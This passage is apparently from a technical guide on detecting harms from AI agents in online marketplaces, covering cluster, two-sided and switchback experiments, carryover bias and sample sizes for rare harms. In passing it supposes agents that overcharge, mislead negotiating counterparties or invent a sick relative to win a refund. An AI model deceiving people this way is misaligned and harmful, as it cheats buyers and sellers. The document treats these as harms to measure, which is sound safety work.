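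Larger clusters contain more of the competition between sellers but leave fewer units to compare. Suppose a pricing agent raises a seller's own prices by 2%, and a full rollout would raise all prices by another 2% because rivals follow. Sellers' price changes have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, ρ is 0.02, and the platform treats half of its 20,000 sellers. The shares of competition inside clusters are also assumed.

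| Sellers per cluster | Clusters | Competition inside | Design effect | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0% | 1.00 | −2.0 | 0.28 | 2.02 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 50% | 1.38 | −1.0 | 0.33 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 200 | 70% | 2.98 | −0.6 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 40 | 90% | 10.98 | −0.2 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. It is lowest for clusters of 100 sellers. In practice ρ usually falls as clusters grow, which would favor somewhat larger ones.

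Clusters also limit how small the first stage of a rollout can be. With 200 clusters, a 1% canary contains only two, and a local promotion in either could look like an effect of the agent. The platform could start with 200 individually chosen sellers to catch obvious faults, then switch to clusters when it is ready to treat perhaps 20 of them, or 10% of the market.

### Assigning buyers and sellers at once

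In two-sided randomization, the platform randomly assigns buyers to treatment or control and does the same for sellers. The agent acts only when a treated buyer deals with a treated seller. *Multiple Randomization Designs* (Masoero, Vijaykumar and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a general class of such experiments, including those with more than two kinds of participant.

This design suits a negotiating agent well. Suppose the agent bargains for sellers, and the platform records the average price of the same kettle for each kind of buyer-seller pair.

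| Buyer | Seller | Does the agent act? | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Control | No | $40.00 |
| Treated | Control | No | $40.50 |
| Control | Treated | No | $41.00 |
| Treated | Treated | Yes | $43.00 |

Treated buyers pay control sellers 50 cents more than control buyers do. They may have learned from the agent to expect higher prices. Control buyers pay treated sellers $1 more, perhaps because those sellers raised their opening prices after seeing what the agent could get. The agent took no part in either kind of sale, so both differences are spillovers. What remains is closer to the direct effect:

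43.00 − 40.50 − 41.00 + 40.00 = $1.50.

The three parts add up to the $3 difference between the last row and the first. An experiment that randomized only buyers or only sellers would have just one kind of control pair, with no second control group to check for a spillover. The $3 may differ from the full-rollout effect because treated buyers still meet control sellers. The measured difference approaches that effect as the treated shares on both sides approach 100%.

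These calculations assume what Masoero and colleagues call local interference. Under this assumption, the outcome for a buyer and a seller can depend only on whether the agent acts for that pair, the share of sellers for whom the agent acts with that buyer, and the share of buyers for whom it acts with that seller.

Shared stock can break this assumption. If treated buyers and sellers trade all the cheap kettles by noon, control buyers pay more to control sellers in the afternoon. The first row of the table then no longer shows a market without the agent. If all four prices rose by the same amount, comparing them would not reveal the increase.

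Johari and colleagues examined two-sided randomization in their model of customers booking from limited stock, where effects reach the whole market. Randomizing customers works in that model when listings are plentiful, but randomizing listings works better when they are scarce. A customer who finds a single free listing either books it or leaves, so listings don't compete with each other. The bias from randomizing listings becomes very small, but so does the effect of a full rollout on bookings. Between these extremes, randomizing only customers or only listings gives biased estimates, and two-sided randomization with a suitable correction works better.

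The platform can also adjust the shares of customers and listings it treats as the market changes. When customers are scarce, it treats nearly all listings and only some customers, which is close to an ordinary customer experiment. When listings are scarce, it does the opposite. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (Li and Zhao, 2021) found that randomizing the less biased side often has little effect on variance, but choosing the least biased treated share can increase it.

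In simulations by Johari and colleagues, cluster designs did better than two-sided designs when customers strongly preferred one group of listings. When customers liked all listings about equally, cluster designs removed little bias and two-sided randomization did better. The estimates with the least bias also varied the most. The simulations gave cluster designs an advantage by assuming that the platform knew the true groups.

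Low power is a particular problem in a canary. If the marketplace treats 1% of buyers and 1% of sellers, only 0.01% of its orders, or about 100 a day, involve both a treated buyer and a treated seller. If it treats half of each side, each of the four combinations of treated and untreated buyers and sellers has about 250,000 orders a day. *Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) warns that power can also be low when one side of the market is small. It proposes adjusting for earlier data, such as how much each buyer spent with each seller in a previous period.

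Many agents can't be assigned by buyer-seller pair. Holtz and colleagues note that a platform can deliver a new pricing tool only to a seller and a new search algorithm only to a buyer. Turning on a pricing agent for some pairs would charge buyers different prices for the same item. A ranking agent orders many listings at once, so Johari and colleagues recommend randomizing customers instead. Agents that bid for ads on an outside search engine can't be assigned by pair either, because the advertiser can't assign the people who search to groups. Assignment by pair suits agents that deal with one buyer and one seller at a time, such as those that negotiate, answer questions about an item or handle a refund.

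### The double diagonal estimator

Two-sided experiments produce four totals, and platforms can combine them in different ways. The standard estimate scales up the bookings from treated pairs and subtracts the scaled-up bookings from all the other pairs. Let Q₁₁ be bookings by treated customers of treated listings, Q₁₀ bookings by treated customers of control listings, and so on. If c is the treated share of customers and l the treated share of listings, the standard estimate is

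Q₁₁/(cl) − (Q₁₀ + Q₀₁ + Q₀₀)/(1 − cl).

*The Double Diagonal Estimator* proposes comparing all bookings of treated listings with all bookings of control listings:

(Q₁₁ + Q₀₁)/l − (Q₁₀ + Q₀₀)/(1 − l).

In the paper's model, a change that raises bookings leaves fewer listings free, and the effect of a full rollout equals the drop in free listings. The numbers of treated and control listings still free during the experiment therefore give some indication of how the number of free listings would change after a full rollout.

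Consider a simple version of this model with 10,000 listings and a feature that makes them 25% more attractive. In each period 10,000 customers arrive, and booked listings become free again after one period on average. For each customer, the appeal of leaving without a booking equals the combined appeal of all 10,000 listings without the feature. Releasing the feature to everyone would raise bookings from 3,820 to 4,202 per period, a gain of 382. With half of each side treated, the experiment would produce these bookings:

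| | Treated listings | Control listings |
|---|---|---|
| Treated customers | 1,104 | 924 |
| Control customers | 924 | 967 |

The standard estimate is 1,104/0.25 − 2,815/0.75 = 663, which is 74% too high. The double diagonal estimate is 2,028/0.5 − 1,891/0.5 = 274, which is 28% too low. The paper proves that the first estimate is too high and the second too low for small improvements in a balanced market with one type of customer and one type of listing. A platform in a similar market could calculate both and expect the true effect to lie between them.

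The new estimate had the lowest bias in 35 of 40 simulated markets. Its median bias was 20.5% of the true effect, compared with 117.1% for the standard estimate. In markets with an extreme shortage of customers or listings, its median bias was 94.1%. It was worse than the standard estimate when the change helped some matches and hurt others, and when customers had very attractive alternatives.

The paper does not examine how much either estimate varies by chance, and its results concern bookings rather than harm. If losses follow the same pattern as gains, the double diagonal estimate would understate the damage from an agent that drives buyers away. A platform could use this estimate to describe the likely range, but should not rely on it alone to decide that an agent passes a guardrail.

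### The cost of isolating two markets

A platform can prevent treated and control units from trading with each other by putting them in separate markets. It assigns the same share of its buyers and sellers to each market and shows buyers only the sellers in their own market. The video platform that split its viewers and creators into three groups used this method to get a benchmark free of interference.

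Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured how the separation itself affects viewing at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Two groups, each with 10% of viewers, used the same algorithm, but one could see new posts from 70% of creators and the other from 10%. In the group with fewer creators, viewers spent 12.3% less time watching new posts and finished 19.0% fewer of them. In a smaller market with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the drops were 29.8% and 41.8%.

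Viewers had fewer good matches to choose from. The number of posts that reached the final stage of ranking hardly changed in a later test, so the system was filling the gaps with posts that people liked less. Shen and colleagues model the loss as

1 − p^(1/α),

where p is the share of creators that a viewer can still see, and α depends on how much better the very best matches are than the rest. For viewing time, α was about 14.9. Total platform size does not appear in the formula, so a larger platform would lose the same percentage. Snap's data could not rule out other models in which the loss slowly shrinks as a platform grows.

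To keep the loss of viewing time below 5%, each market would need 47% of all creators and viewers. No pair of separate markets could keep the loss of finished posts below 5%, because each would need more than half of the platform. Even a 10% limit would require 21% to 38% of the platform in each market. The formula underestimated the losses in the 2% market, so losses in other very small markets may also be higher than it predicts.

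The loss affects both markets, so it mostly cancels when the company compares them. But the company learns how a feature performs in a market that works less well than the one where the feature will launch. Shen and colleagues recommend first running a test without any new feature, setting a limit on the acceptable loss, and choosing another design if no market size keeps the loss within that limit.

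Isolating markets could change the harm that pricing agents cause. Suppose four sellers offer the same kettle and each isolated market gets a random 10% of sellers. A given market then has a 66% chance of including none of the four, and only a 5% chance of including two or more. A pricing agent would rarely face a rival, so it might charge more than it would in the full market. This error does not cancel, because it changes the agent's effect rather than the starting price. Putting all four sellers in the same market would preserve the competition, as long as their customers can shop there too.

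### Which harms suit which unit

The choice depends on who could be hurt and on what the platform is able to assign.

| Harm | Unit to randomize | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A shopping agent overpays or buys the wrong item for its own user | Individual buyers, especially when stock is plentiful | Misses losses to sellers and other buyers |
| A pricing agent overcharges, and rivals copy it or run out of stock | Clusters of competing sellers | Harm that crosses clusters, including through a shared model |
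| Buyers' agents deceive sellers | Sellers grouped with their regular buyers | Leaves out the largest sellers |
| A negotiating agent gets better terms by misleading the other side | Buyers and sellers separately, compared by pair | Misses harm that reaches every pair |
| A ranking agent promotes listings with false claims | Individual buyers, or clusters of buyers and sellers who trade locally | Buyers still share stock, and their clicks may train both versions |
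| One agent or model changes prices in every cluster | The whole market, switched on and off over time | Effects that last after the agent is switched off |
| A rare, severe harm to the agent's own user | Individual users, to keep the design effect at 1 | Too few cases in a small canary |

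## Switching the whole market on and off over time

When an agent affects every cluster of sellers through a shared model, a cluster experiment has no unaffected control group. The platform can instead compare the market with itself by turning the agent on for everyone in some periods and off for everyone in others. If it chooses the periods at random, the experiment is called a switchback. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the idea to studies of dairy cows around 1940, in which researchers alternated each cow's diet and compared its milk yields. Ride-hailing companies and online marketplaces now use the same design to test prices and matching algorithms.

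### From coin flip to estimate

A switchback has five steps:

1. Choose the market that will switch as a whole. For restaurant meals this could be one city. For kettles that sellers ship anywhere, it is the whole marketplace.
2. Choose the length of a period. Ride-hailing companies often use one or two hours and run the experiment for a few weeks.
3. At the start of each period, flip a coin to decide whether the agent is on or off for everyone.
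4. Discard or adjust for the time just after each switch, when the market still shows the effects of the previous version.
5. Subtract the average outcome in the off periods from the average outcome in the on periods.

Switching the whole market on and off removes interference within a period because treated and control sellers never trade side by side. It can therefore detect the pricing agent whose only effect is a spillover, which a comparison of sellers misses. If the harm appears and disappears with that agent, a day with it has about 200 serious harms and a day without it has about 100.

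A before-and-after comparison also treats the whole market at once, but it switches only once. If the platform turned the agent on in late November, the holiday rush would look like an effect of the agent. A switchback randomly assigns on and off periods across busy and quiet days, so such differences tend to balance out as the number of periods grows. However, Hu and Wager point out that an experiment in December estimates only the effect of using the new version throughout December, and applying the result to July requires further assumptions.

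A switchback also exposes many more people than a small canary. With the agent on half the time, the example market would average 50 extra serious harms a day, compared with one a day in a 1% canary. The platform should therefore run a canary first to find the obvious faults.

### A harm that arrives a day late

Carryover is an effect of treatment that lasts into a later period with a different assignment. If the pricing agent sells goods so cheaply that it uses up the next day's stock, buyers face the shortage and the $150 kettles the day after the agent was on. In this example, if the platform switches daily, the expected number of serious harms depends only on the previous day's assignment.

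| Agent yesterday | Agent today | Serious harms today |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 100 |
| Off | On | 100 |
| On | Off | 200 |
| On | On | 200 |

With a fair coin, half of the on days follow an on day and half follow an off day, so they average 150 serious harms. The off days also average 150, so the estimated effect is zero. A fixed schedule that alternates daily would be worse. Every on day would follow an off day and have 100 serious harms, while every off day would have 200, so the agent would appear to prevent 100 serious harms a day when it causes 100.

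*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the same failure with 14 days of sales records for 10,000 items from an online store. The researchers added artificial effects to the records, so they knew the correct answer. When treatment raised an item's sales only on the following day, by 0.2 in their units, the ordinary estimate was too low by about the same amount, and the test failed to detect the effect in 97% to 98% of simulated experiments.

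The remedy is to use only days that follow a day with the same assignment. In the table, subtracting the off-off days from the on-on days gives the correct effect of 100. In simulations by Missault and colleagues, this estimate had almost no bias. It missed the delayed effect 25% of the time when they balanced the schedule so that each item spent half its days in treatment and half the items were in treatment each day. With unbalanced coin flips, it missed the effect 72% of the time. When there is no carryover, discarding days makes a real effect easier to miss. With a balanced schedule and an immediate effect of 0.2, the ordinary estimate missed the effect in 10% of experiments, compared with 24% for the estimate that discards days.

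Late complaints can cause a similar error. In the earlier example, only 20% of complaints arrived within two days, so most complaints about orders placed on an "on" day would arrive on days that are equally likely to be on or off. With daily switching, a platform that counted complaints by arrival date would detect at most about a fifth of the harm. It should assign each complaint to the date of the order.

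Carryover can also favor one version over another. Hu and Wager describe a delivery platform that compares two algorithms for assigning jobs. The greedy algorithm always picks the nearest worker, while the optimized one keeps workers free in places that will soon need them. After each switch, the new algorithm starts with workers where the previous one left them. The greedy algorithm therefore starts with well-placed workers and performs unusually well, while the optimized one starts with badly placed workers. As a result, the experiment can severely understate the benefit of the optimized algorithm. A pricing agent that saves enough stock for the next day would be at the same disadvantage when compared with one that sells out.

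### Choosing the length of a period

*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) explains the trade-off in choosing how long each period lasts. Frequent switching balances treatment and control over time, while longer periods give earlier effects time to fade.

Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, worked out the best schedule for the case where carryover ends after a known time. Let T be the number of periods, let r be the number of periods for which an effect lasts, and let Yₜ be the outcome in period t. Their estimate uses a period only if the assignment has stayed the same for that period and the r periods before it:

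estimate = [1/(T − r)] × Σ [Yₜ × onₜ/P(onₜ = 1) − Yₜ × offₜ/P(offₜ = 1)],

where the sum runs from period r + 1 to period T. Here onₜ is 1 if the agent was on throughout that run and 0 otherwise, and offₜ is the same for an agent that was off. Dividing by the probability of such a run gives more weight to runs that the schedule rarely produces.

In four days of the stock example, a daily coin flip happens to give on, on, off, off. If the agent was off beforehand, the daily harms are 100, 200, 200 and 100. Carryover lasts one day, so r is 1. Only day 2 (on after on) and day 4 (off after off) count, and each of these two-day runs had a probability of 1/4. The estimate is (4 × 200 − 4 × 100)/3 = 133. The correct value is 100, but the method gives that only on average over all 16 possible schedules, and four days are far too few for a reliable estimate.

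Flipping the coin too often wastes data because long unbroken runs become rare, while flipping it too seldom leaves few independent assignments. Bojinov and colleagues looked for the schedule with the smallest variance under the least favorable outcomes. They found that the platform should flip a fair coin once every r periods, where r is the length of the carryover, except that the first and last blocks should be twice as long. If the effect of a new fare lasts two hours, the company should flip every two hours, whether it records outcomes hourly or half-hourly. Blocks as short as the carryover still provide useful data because the coin repeats the previous assignment half the time, and the second of two matching blocks has no carryover from the other assignment.

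Many effects fade without ending at a definite time. Hu and Wager assume that the influence of an earlier assignment shrinks at least as fast as e^(−k/τ) after k periods, where τ describes how slowly the market forgets. If the platform uses all the data, the carryover bias is roughly proportional to 1/l, where l is the length of a block, because the contaminated time after each switch becomes a smaller part of the block. The variance is roughly proportional to l/T, because longer blocks mean fewer coin flips. The average squared error is therefore about

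A/l² + B × l/T,

where A and B are constants that depend on the market. This is smallest when l grows in proportion to T^(1/3), and the typical error then shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3). Halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long, compared with four times as long if there were no carryover.

Discarding a burn-in, the first part of each block, makes the error shrink at almost the faster rate again. But this works only if the agent has about the same effect in the discarded time as in the rest. If every block starts at midnight and the platform always drops the first six hours, it never measures the agent's effect during those hours. Hu and Wager propose a correction that again relies on coin flips that repeat the previous assignment. After such a flip, nothing has switched, so the platform can keep the early hours. It counts them about twice to make up for the early hours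 it discards after switches.

An example in which harm builds slowly shows how much these choices matter. Suppose rivals gradually respond to the pricing agent, so that after x days with the agent on, the market has 100 × (1 − e^(−x/7)) extra serious harms a day. After the agent is turned off, the harm fades at the same rate. The table gives the expected estimate from a 24-week experiment. The correct estimate is 100 extra serious harms a day, the level the market approaches if the agent stays on.

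| Days per block | Coin flips | Estimate from all days | Estimate from the last day of each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 13 | 13 |
| 7 | 24 | 41 | 63 |
| 14 | 12 | 60 | 86 |
| 28 | 6 | 77 | 98 |

With the earlier margin of 50 extra serious harms a day, daily switching would miss this agent even with perfect measurements, and so would weekly switching if the platform used data from every day. Four-week blocks give a nearly correct estimate on their last day, but the whole experiment would then have only six random assignments and would cause about 8,400 extra serious harms.

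An engineer who looks only at which version was running each day would wrongly blame the old version for harm that follows the same agent's removal. If the platform turns the agent off after a long time on, the market has 187 serious harms on the first day without it, 165 on the third and 137 on the seventh.

### A gain of 20 that looks like a loss

Carryover can reverse the sign of an estimate as well as shrink it. Pankratev (2026), in *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments*, simulated a market with 200 regions in which each region switched at random every hour for a day. Permanent treatment would have raised the average outcome, which was about 2,000, by 20.

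In the simulation, the assignments of the previous three hours affected a region's outcome whenever they differed from the current one. At the strongest setting, a region that had just switched on after three hours off was 16 below its normal level, but would have been 20 above it if the treatment had stayed on. A region that had just switched off was 36 above normal. The estimated effect averaged about −18 to −20, a loss almost as large as the true gain. At a third of that strength, the estimate had the right sign but was only 5 or 6.

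Pankratev compared a simple difference in means with methods that use predictions to remove random variation. Without carryover, a machine-learning prediction of each outcome cut the standard error in half. With the strongest carryover, the simple comparison gave a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction 11% of the time. Adding the prediction raised this to 29%, and a method that also modeled the chance of treatment raised it to 38%. All the methods had nearly the same bias, so the more precise ones were more likely to give a wrong result that was statistically significant.

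Pankratev suggests that a large difference between adjusted and unadjusted estimates can be a sign of interference. But in these simulations, every method produced roughly the same wrong estimate, so agreement between them does little to rule out interference.

The strength of the carryover was an assumption, chosen to make the reversal visible, but reversals also appear in real data. Pankratev cites Xiong, Chin and Taylor, who estimated 890 curves of cumulative effects from experiments at a ride-hailing company and found that 68% changed sign as the treatment lasted longer. A pricing agent could cause a similar reversal by cutting prices, which would save buyers money at first but harm them once the cheap stock had gone. An experiment with a short on period would measure only the savings.

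### Why millions of orders may not be enough

The example marketplace receives 14 million orders in two weeks, but a switchback that changes the whole market once a day has only 14 independent assignments. According to *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026), a switchback's power depends on the length of its blocks and how much data the platform discards after each switch, as well as on the number of observations.

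An exact randomization test makes the limit easy to see. It assumes that the agent never has any effect, so every schedule would have produced the same outcomes. In the procedure Bojinov and colleagues describe, the analyst keeps the recorded outcomes fixed, draws many new schedules with the same coin-flip rule, and recalculates the estimate for each. The p-value is the share of schedules that give an estimate at least as far from zero as the real one.

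Four coin flips produce 16 possible schedules. Even if the real schedule gives the largest difference, the schedule with on and off swapped gives an equally large one in the other direction. The p-value from a difference in means therefore can't fall below 2/16, or 12.5%, no matter how many orders each block contains. With the six four-week blocks in the earlier table, the lowest possible value is 2/64, or about 3%.

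Carryover complicates the test further. Assuming only that permanent use of the agent has no effect does not determine the outcome on a day when the agent was on after being off the day before. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* therefore reassigns only stretches that had the same treatment throughout and leaves the rest of the schedule fixed. It also provides a test for carryover, which a platform could run before deciding how much data to discard.

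A platform can get more assignments by switching several regions separately. Pankratev (2026), in *Powerful Switchback Experiments*, derives a formula for the variance of the estimate in this case. A cell is one region in one period, and each cell has its own coin flip. With J regions, H periods and N orders in total, the variance is approximately

4σ²(total)/N + [4σ²(macro)/(JH)] × (1 + cv²).

The first term is the variance of an ordinary A/B test that randomizes individual orders. The second is the variance added by randomizing cells instead. The macro variance, σ²(macro), comes from shocks shared by a whole region, period or cell, such as a storm that delays every delivery in one city. The term cv measures how much cell sizes vary, as it does for cluster sizes in the design effect for unequal clusters. If a cell is large, a single storm can affect thousands of orders that are all in the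 same group.

In Pankratev's example, each cell has 20 observations on average, cv is 1.5, and macro shocks account for 20% of the total variance. Leaving out the common factor 4σ²(total)/(JH), the two terms are

- ordinary A/B variance: 1/20 = 0.05
- switchback penalty: 0.20 × (1 + 1.5²) = 0.20 × 3.25 = 0.65.

The total is 0.70, which is 14 times the A/B test's 0.05, so the switchback needs 14 times as much data for the same power. Ten times as many orders in each cell would lower the total only to 0.655, because the larger term doesn't depend on the number of orders. If all the cells were the same size, the total would be 0.25, and the switchback would need 5 times as much data as an A/B test.

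More regions or more periods reduce both terms. But the formula assumes no carryover, so dividing the same two weeks into shorter periods can just trade variance for bias. In Pankratev's simulations, the formula's estimate was usually within about 7% of the actual variance. It was too high when region sizes differed greatly or when there were ten or fewer cells. The formula doesn't apply to a market with only one region.

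The platform can also reduce the penalty without collecting more data. In the same example, halving the macro variance lowers the total by 0.325, while halving the variation between individual orders lowers it by 0.02. Predicting local demand and delays is therefore about 16 times as useful as predicting each order. Giving every cell equal weight reduces the total from 0.70 to 0.33, but a quiet village then counts as much as a large city. If an agent does most of its harm in cities, that average could understate the harm to the market.

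Schedules that give each region equal time on and off, or give opposite assignments to regions of similar size, remove part of the penalty. Pankratev shows that no schedule fixed in advance can balance shocks specific to one region in one period, because nobody knows when they will happen.

### Regions and products on separate schedules

If units are switched separately, buyers can move between kettles that have the agent on and kettles that have it off, a risk that the whole-market design avoids. Missault and colleagues propose a method that assumes no spillovers between items, and they recommend grouping competing products first.

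Experimenters used both a switchback and an ordinary experiment to test a machine-learning model that rewrote product titles. They grouped about 1.3 million items into 99,443 families, such as different colors of the same phone. For two weeks, they switched the new titles on and off for 17,000 families on separate balanced schedules. They ran the ordinary experiment on the other 82,443 families for four weeks. The new titles reduced sales by an estimated 2.6% in both experiments. The 95% margin of error was about 1.8 percentage points in the switchback and 3.8 in the larger, longer experiment, so the loss was statistically significant only in the switchback. The switchback compared each family with itself, which removed much of the variation between popular and unpopular products.

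The design also suits pricing agents because every customer sees the same price at a given moment when the platform switches a product as a whole. Missault and colleagues note that charging individual customers different prices in an experiment could amount to price discrimination.

With only a few dozen regions, chance can put unusual regions in the same group. In France, for instance, the Paris region differs greatly from the rest in size and economic activity. In *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments*, Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by checking each assignment before using it. At the start of every period, a computer draws a random assignment and compares the recent outcomes of the two groups. If they differ too much, it draws again. In most of their simulations, it accepted about 1 draw in 100.

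To handle carryover from one period to the next, the researchers divide the regions by their previous assignment. Half of the regions that were on stay on, and half of those that were off stay off, with the same check for balance within each group. The estimate then compares the quarter of all regions that have been on for two periods with the quarter that have been off for two. In simulations where carryover lasted one period, this estimate had lower errors than one from ordinary random assignment. When earlier assignments mattered for longer, the bias grew and the advantage shrank, because balancing the groups doesn't remove the older effects.

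Last period's count of serious harms would predict little, since most regions would have few cases or none, so a marketplace would do better to balance regions on prices, stock levels and demand. It also needs enough regions to estimate uncertainty accurately. In Pankratev's simulations with ten regions, intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so only about 82% of the time.

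### What an agent leaves behind

Ride-hailing is a good setting for switchbacks because fares and driver positions usually return to normal within hours. Agents can have longer-lasting effects. Hu and Wager assume that the influence of past conditions on the market gradually fades, so their results don't cover effects that accumulate or persist.

Depleted stock is the easiest problem to handle because the platform can see it. If sellers restock within two days, the platform can discard the first two days of data after each switch. It should check stock levels before resuming the comparison, since popular products may take longer to restock.

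An agent's stored memories don't fade in the same way. If the old agent can read the new one's note that buyers will pay $44 for a $40 kettle, it may charge $44 in every off period, and the two versions' prices will look the same. The platform can keep a separate memory for each version and restore the matching one at each switch.

As in a cluster experiment, learned policies need separate training data, so the new agent learns from only half of the days. The experiment therefore tests an agent with less experience than it would have after a full rollout, and could miss a harmful strategy that takes months to learn.

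The platform can't reset its rivals or its customers' agents. A shopping agent that sees a high price can check again an hour later and buy when the pricing agent is off. Each postponed purchase moves a sale from the on period to the off period, so the difference in mean sales between the two counts it twice. Short periods make waiting easier. Random switching at least prevents outside agents from predicting the next off period, as they could with a fixed schedule.

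Rivals cause the most difficulty when their response is permanent. If they raise their kettle price to $44 the first time the agent is on and never lower it, the price is the same in every later period, whether the agent is on or off. Longer blocks don't help, and neither does comparing only days with a stable assignment. The original $40 price appears only before the first on period, so the platform can only make a before-and-after comparison.

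The platform can check for this problem by plotting prices and harms for each day after the agent is turned off. If they settle at their earlier level within a few days, it can discard those days and use the rest. If they don't, it should keep some clusters of sellers off for the entire experiment and compare them with the clusters that switch. But this comparison fails if the rivals set one price for the whole country, because the clusters that never had the agent will pay the $44 too.

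## How much data a rare harm needs

Clusters, two-sided experiments and switchbacks can make a harm show up in the comparison, but the platform still has to distinguish it from chance variation. In the marketplace with 20,000 sellers, 1 order in 10,000 already ends in serious harm, so the 1% canary averages one case a day even if the agent is harmless, with none on some days and three on others.

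### Seeing a harm at least once

If each order has a probability p of ending in harm, independently of the others, the chance that n orders all end well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a harm affects one order in 10,000, the chance that the canary includes at least one case is 63% after one day and 95% after three days, or about 30,000 orders. A harm that affects one order in a million would need 300 days to reach the same 95%.

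One case can be enough to stop a release if the harm never happens without the agent, as when an assistant invents a sick relative to win a refund. But a single extreme price in the canary is very weak evidence that the agent caused harm, because sellers who price by hand also charge extreme prices now and then.

The same formula shows what a clean record is worth. After n orders without a harm, the platform can look for the value of p that would have made such a record only 5% likely:

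(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication use 3/n as the upper 95% limit on its risk. After 30,000 orders without a serious harm, the limit is 1 in 10,000, so there could still be 100 serious harms a day at full rollout.

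The rule is less useful for harms that also occur without the agent. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the researchers could have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected 16 cases, so they added a control group of similar size and a larger one from another period.

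An upper limit is also a poor estimate of how often a harm occurs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make side effects nobody has observed look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. For example, suppose a platform looks for ten kinds of harm in 30,000 orders and finds none. The limit for each kind is 1 in 10,000, so adding the ten limits gives 1,000 possible harms a day at a full rollout of a million orders a day. But because the platform saw no harm of any kind, the limit for all ten together is also 1 in 10,000, or 100 a day.

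The paper recommends starting from what is already known about the harm rate. If earlier pricing agents caused 1 serious harm per 10,000 orders, the platform could count that history as 2 harms in 20,000 orders. If the new agent then handles 30,000 orders without serious harm, the combined estimate is 2 in 50,000, or 0.4 per 10,000, with a range of uncertainty around it. The estimate will be too low if the new agent is more dangerous than its predecessors.

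### Detecting a doubling

To find out whether the agent doubles an existing harm, the platform has to compare two rates. Let p₁ and p₀ be the harm rates in the treated and control groups, and n₁ and n₀ their numbers of orders. If orders are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀].

A test at 5% significance requires a measured difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. For power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. With n orders in each group, this gives the standard formula in Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, here without its correction for clusters:

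n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000 requires 7.85 × 0.0003/0.0001², or about 235,000 orders per group. If the canary is small and the control is very large, the control's rate has almost no random error, so its term can be dropped. The canary then needs 7.85 × 0.0002/0.0001², or about 157,000 orders, which takes 16 days at 10,000 orders a day.

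| Change in a harm of 1 per 10,000 | Orders per group, equal groups | Canary orders, very large control | Days for the 1% canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 78,500 | 59,000 | 6 |
| Doubles | 235,000 | 157,000 | 16 |
| Rises by half | 785,000 | 471,000 | 47 |
| Rises by a fifth | 4,317,000 | 2,355,000 | 235 |

The formula slightly overestimates how long a canary needs, because it uses the variance of the doubled rate even to calculate how large a difference chance alone could produce. An exact test of the canary's count against a known control rate would need about 12 days to detect a doubling. With either method, a harm that starts at one in a million takes 100 times as long to detect, which is more than three years.

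The power to detect a rare harm depends much more on the number of harmful orders than on the total number of orders. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) tested this in simulations that kept the number of events fixed while adding ordinary observations. The power of two common tests stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 however large the sample was. With 500 events, every test had a power of 1. Tests on a 2% subsample did almost as well as tests on all the data. A platform that wants to study expensive records, such as full transcripts, could therefore keep every harmful order and a small random share of the rest.

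In the 16-day canary, about 16 serious harms would occur with a harmless agent and about 32 with a harmful one. A 10% canary would reach the same counts in less than two days, with roughly the same 16 extra victims. The larger canary is riskier if the agent much more than doubles the rate of serious harm, because more people are exposed before anyone can react.

Guardrails take longer to test. With the earlier margin of 0.5 per 10,000, a canary needs about 247,000 orders, or 25 days, to give a harmless agent an 80% chance of passing, assuming a one-sided 5% test and a very large control. With five such guardrails, the correction from Schultzberg and colleagues requires a 96% chance of passing each one, so the canary has to run for about 46 days.

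### Orders that resemble each other

These calculations treat every order as independent, but the canary randomizes sellers. If one seller has a faulty product listing, the agent may overcharge dozens of that seller's buyers. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) developed sample-size formulas for such correlated data in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*. They warn that a test with too small a sample will miss real effects even if the analysis is correct.

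Let ρ now be the intracluster correlation between individual orders from the same seller. At ρ = 0.0001, the canary of 200 sellers needs 17 days instead of 16 to detect a doubling. At ρ = 0.001, it needs 73 days.

Larger clusters have a stricter limit. If the platform treats half of its 200 clusters of competing sellers, each group has 100 clusters, and each cluster receives 5,000 orders a day. With m orders per cluster, dividing by the design effect gives the effective sample, the number of unrelated orders that would carry the same information:

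100m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

As the number of orders per cluster, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches 100/ρ but never exceeds it. Near that limit, adding orders makes the measurements of the same 100 clusters more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between the clusters.

| ρ | Spread of cluster harm rates, relative to their mean | Largest effective sample per group | Orders per cluster to detect a doubling |
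|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 3,100 (less than a day) |
| 0.0004 | 2.0 | 250,000 | 40,500 (8 days) |
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 100,000 | No number is enough |

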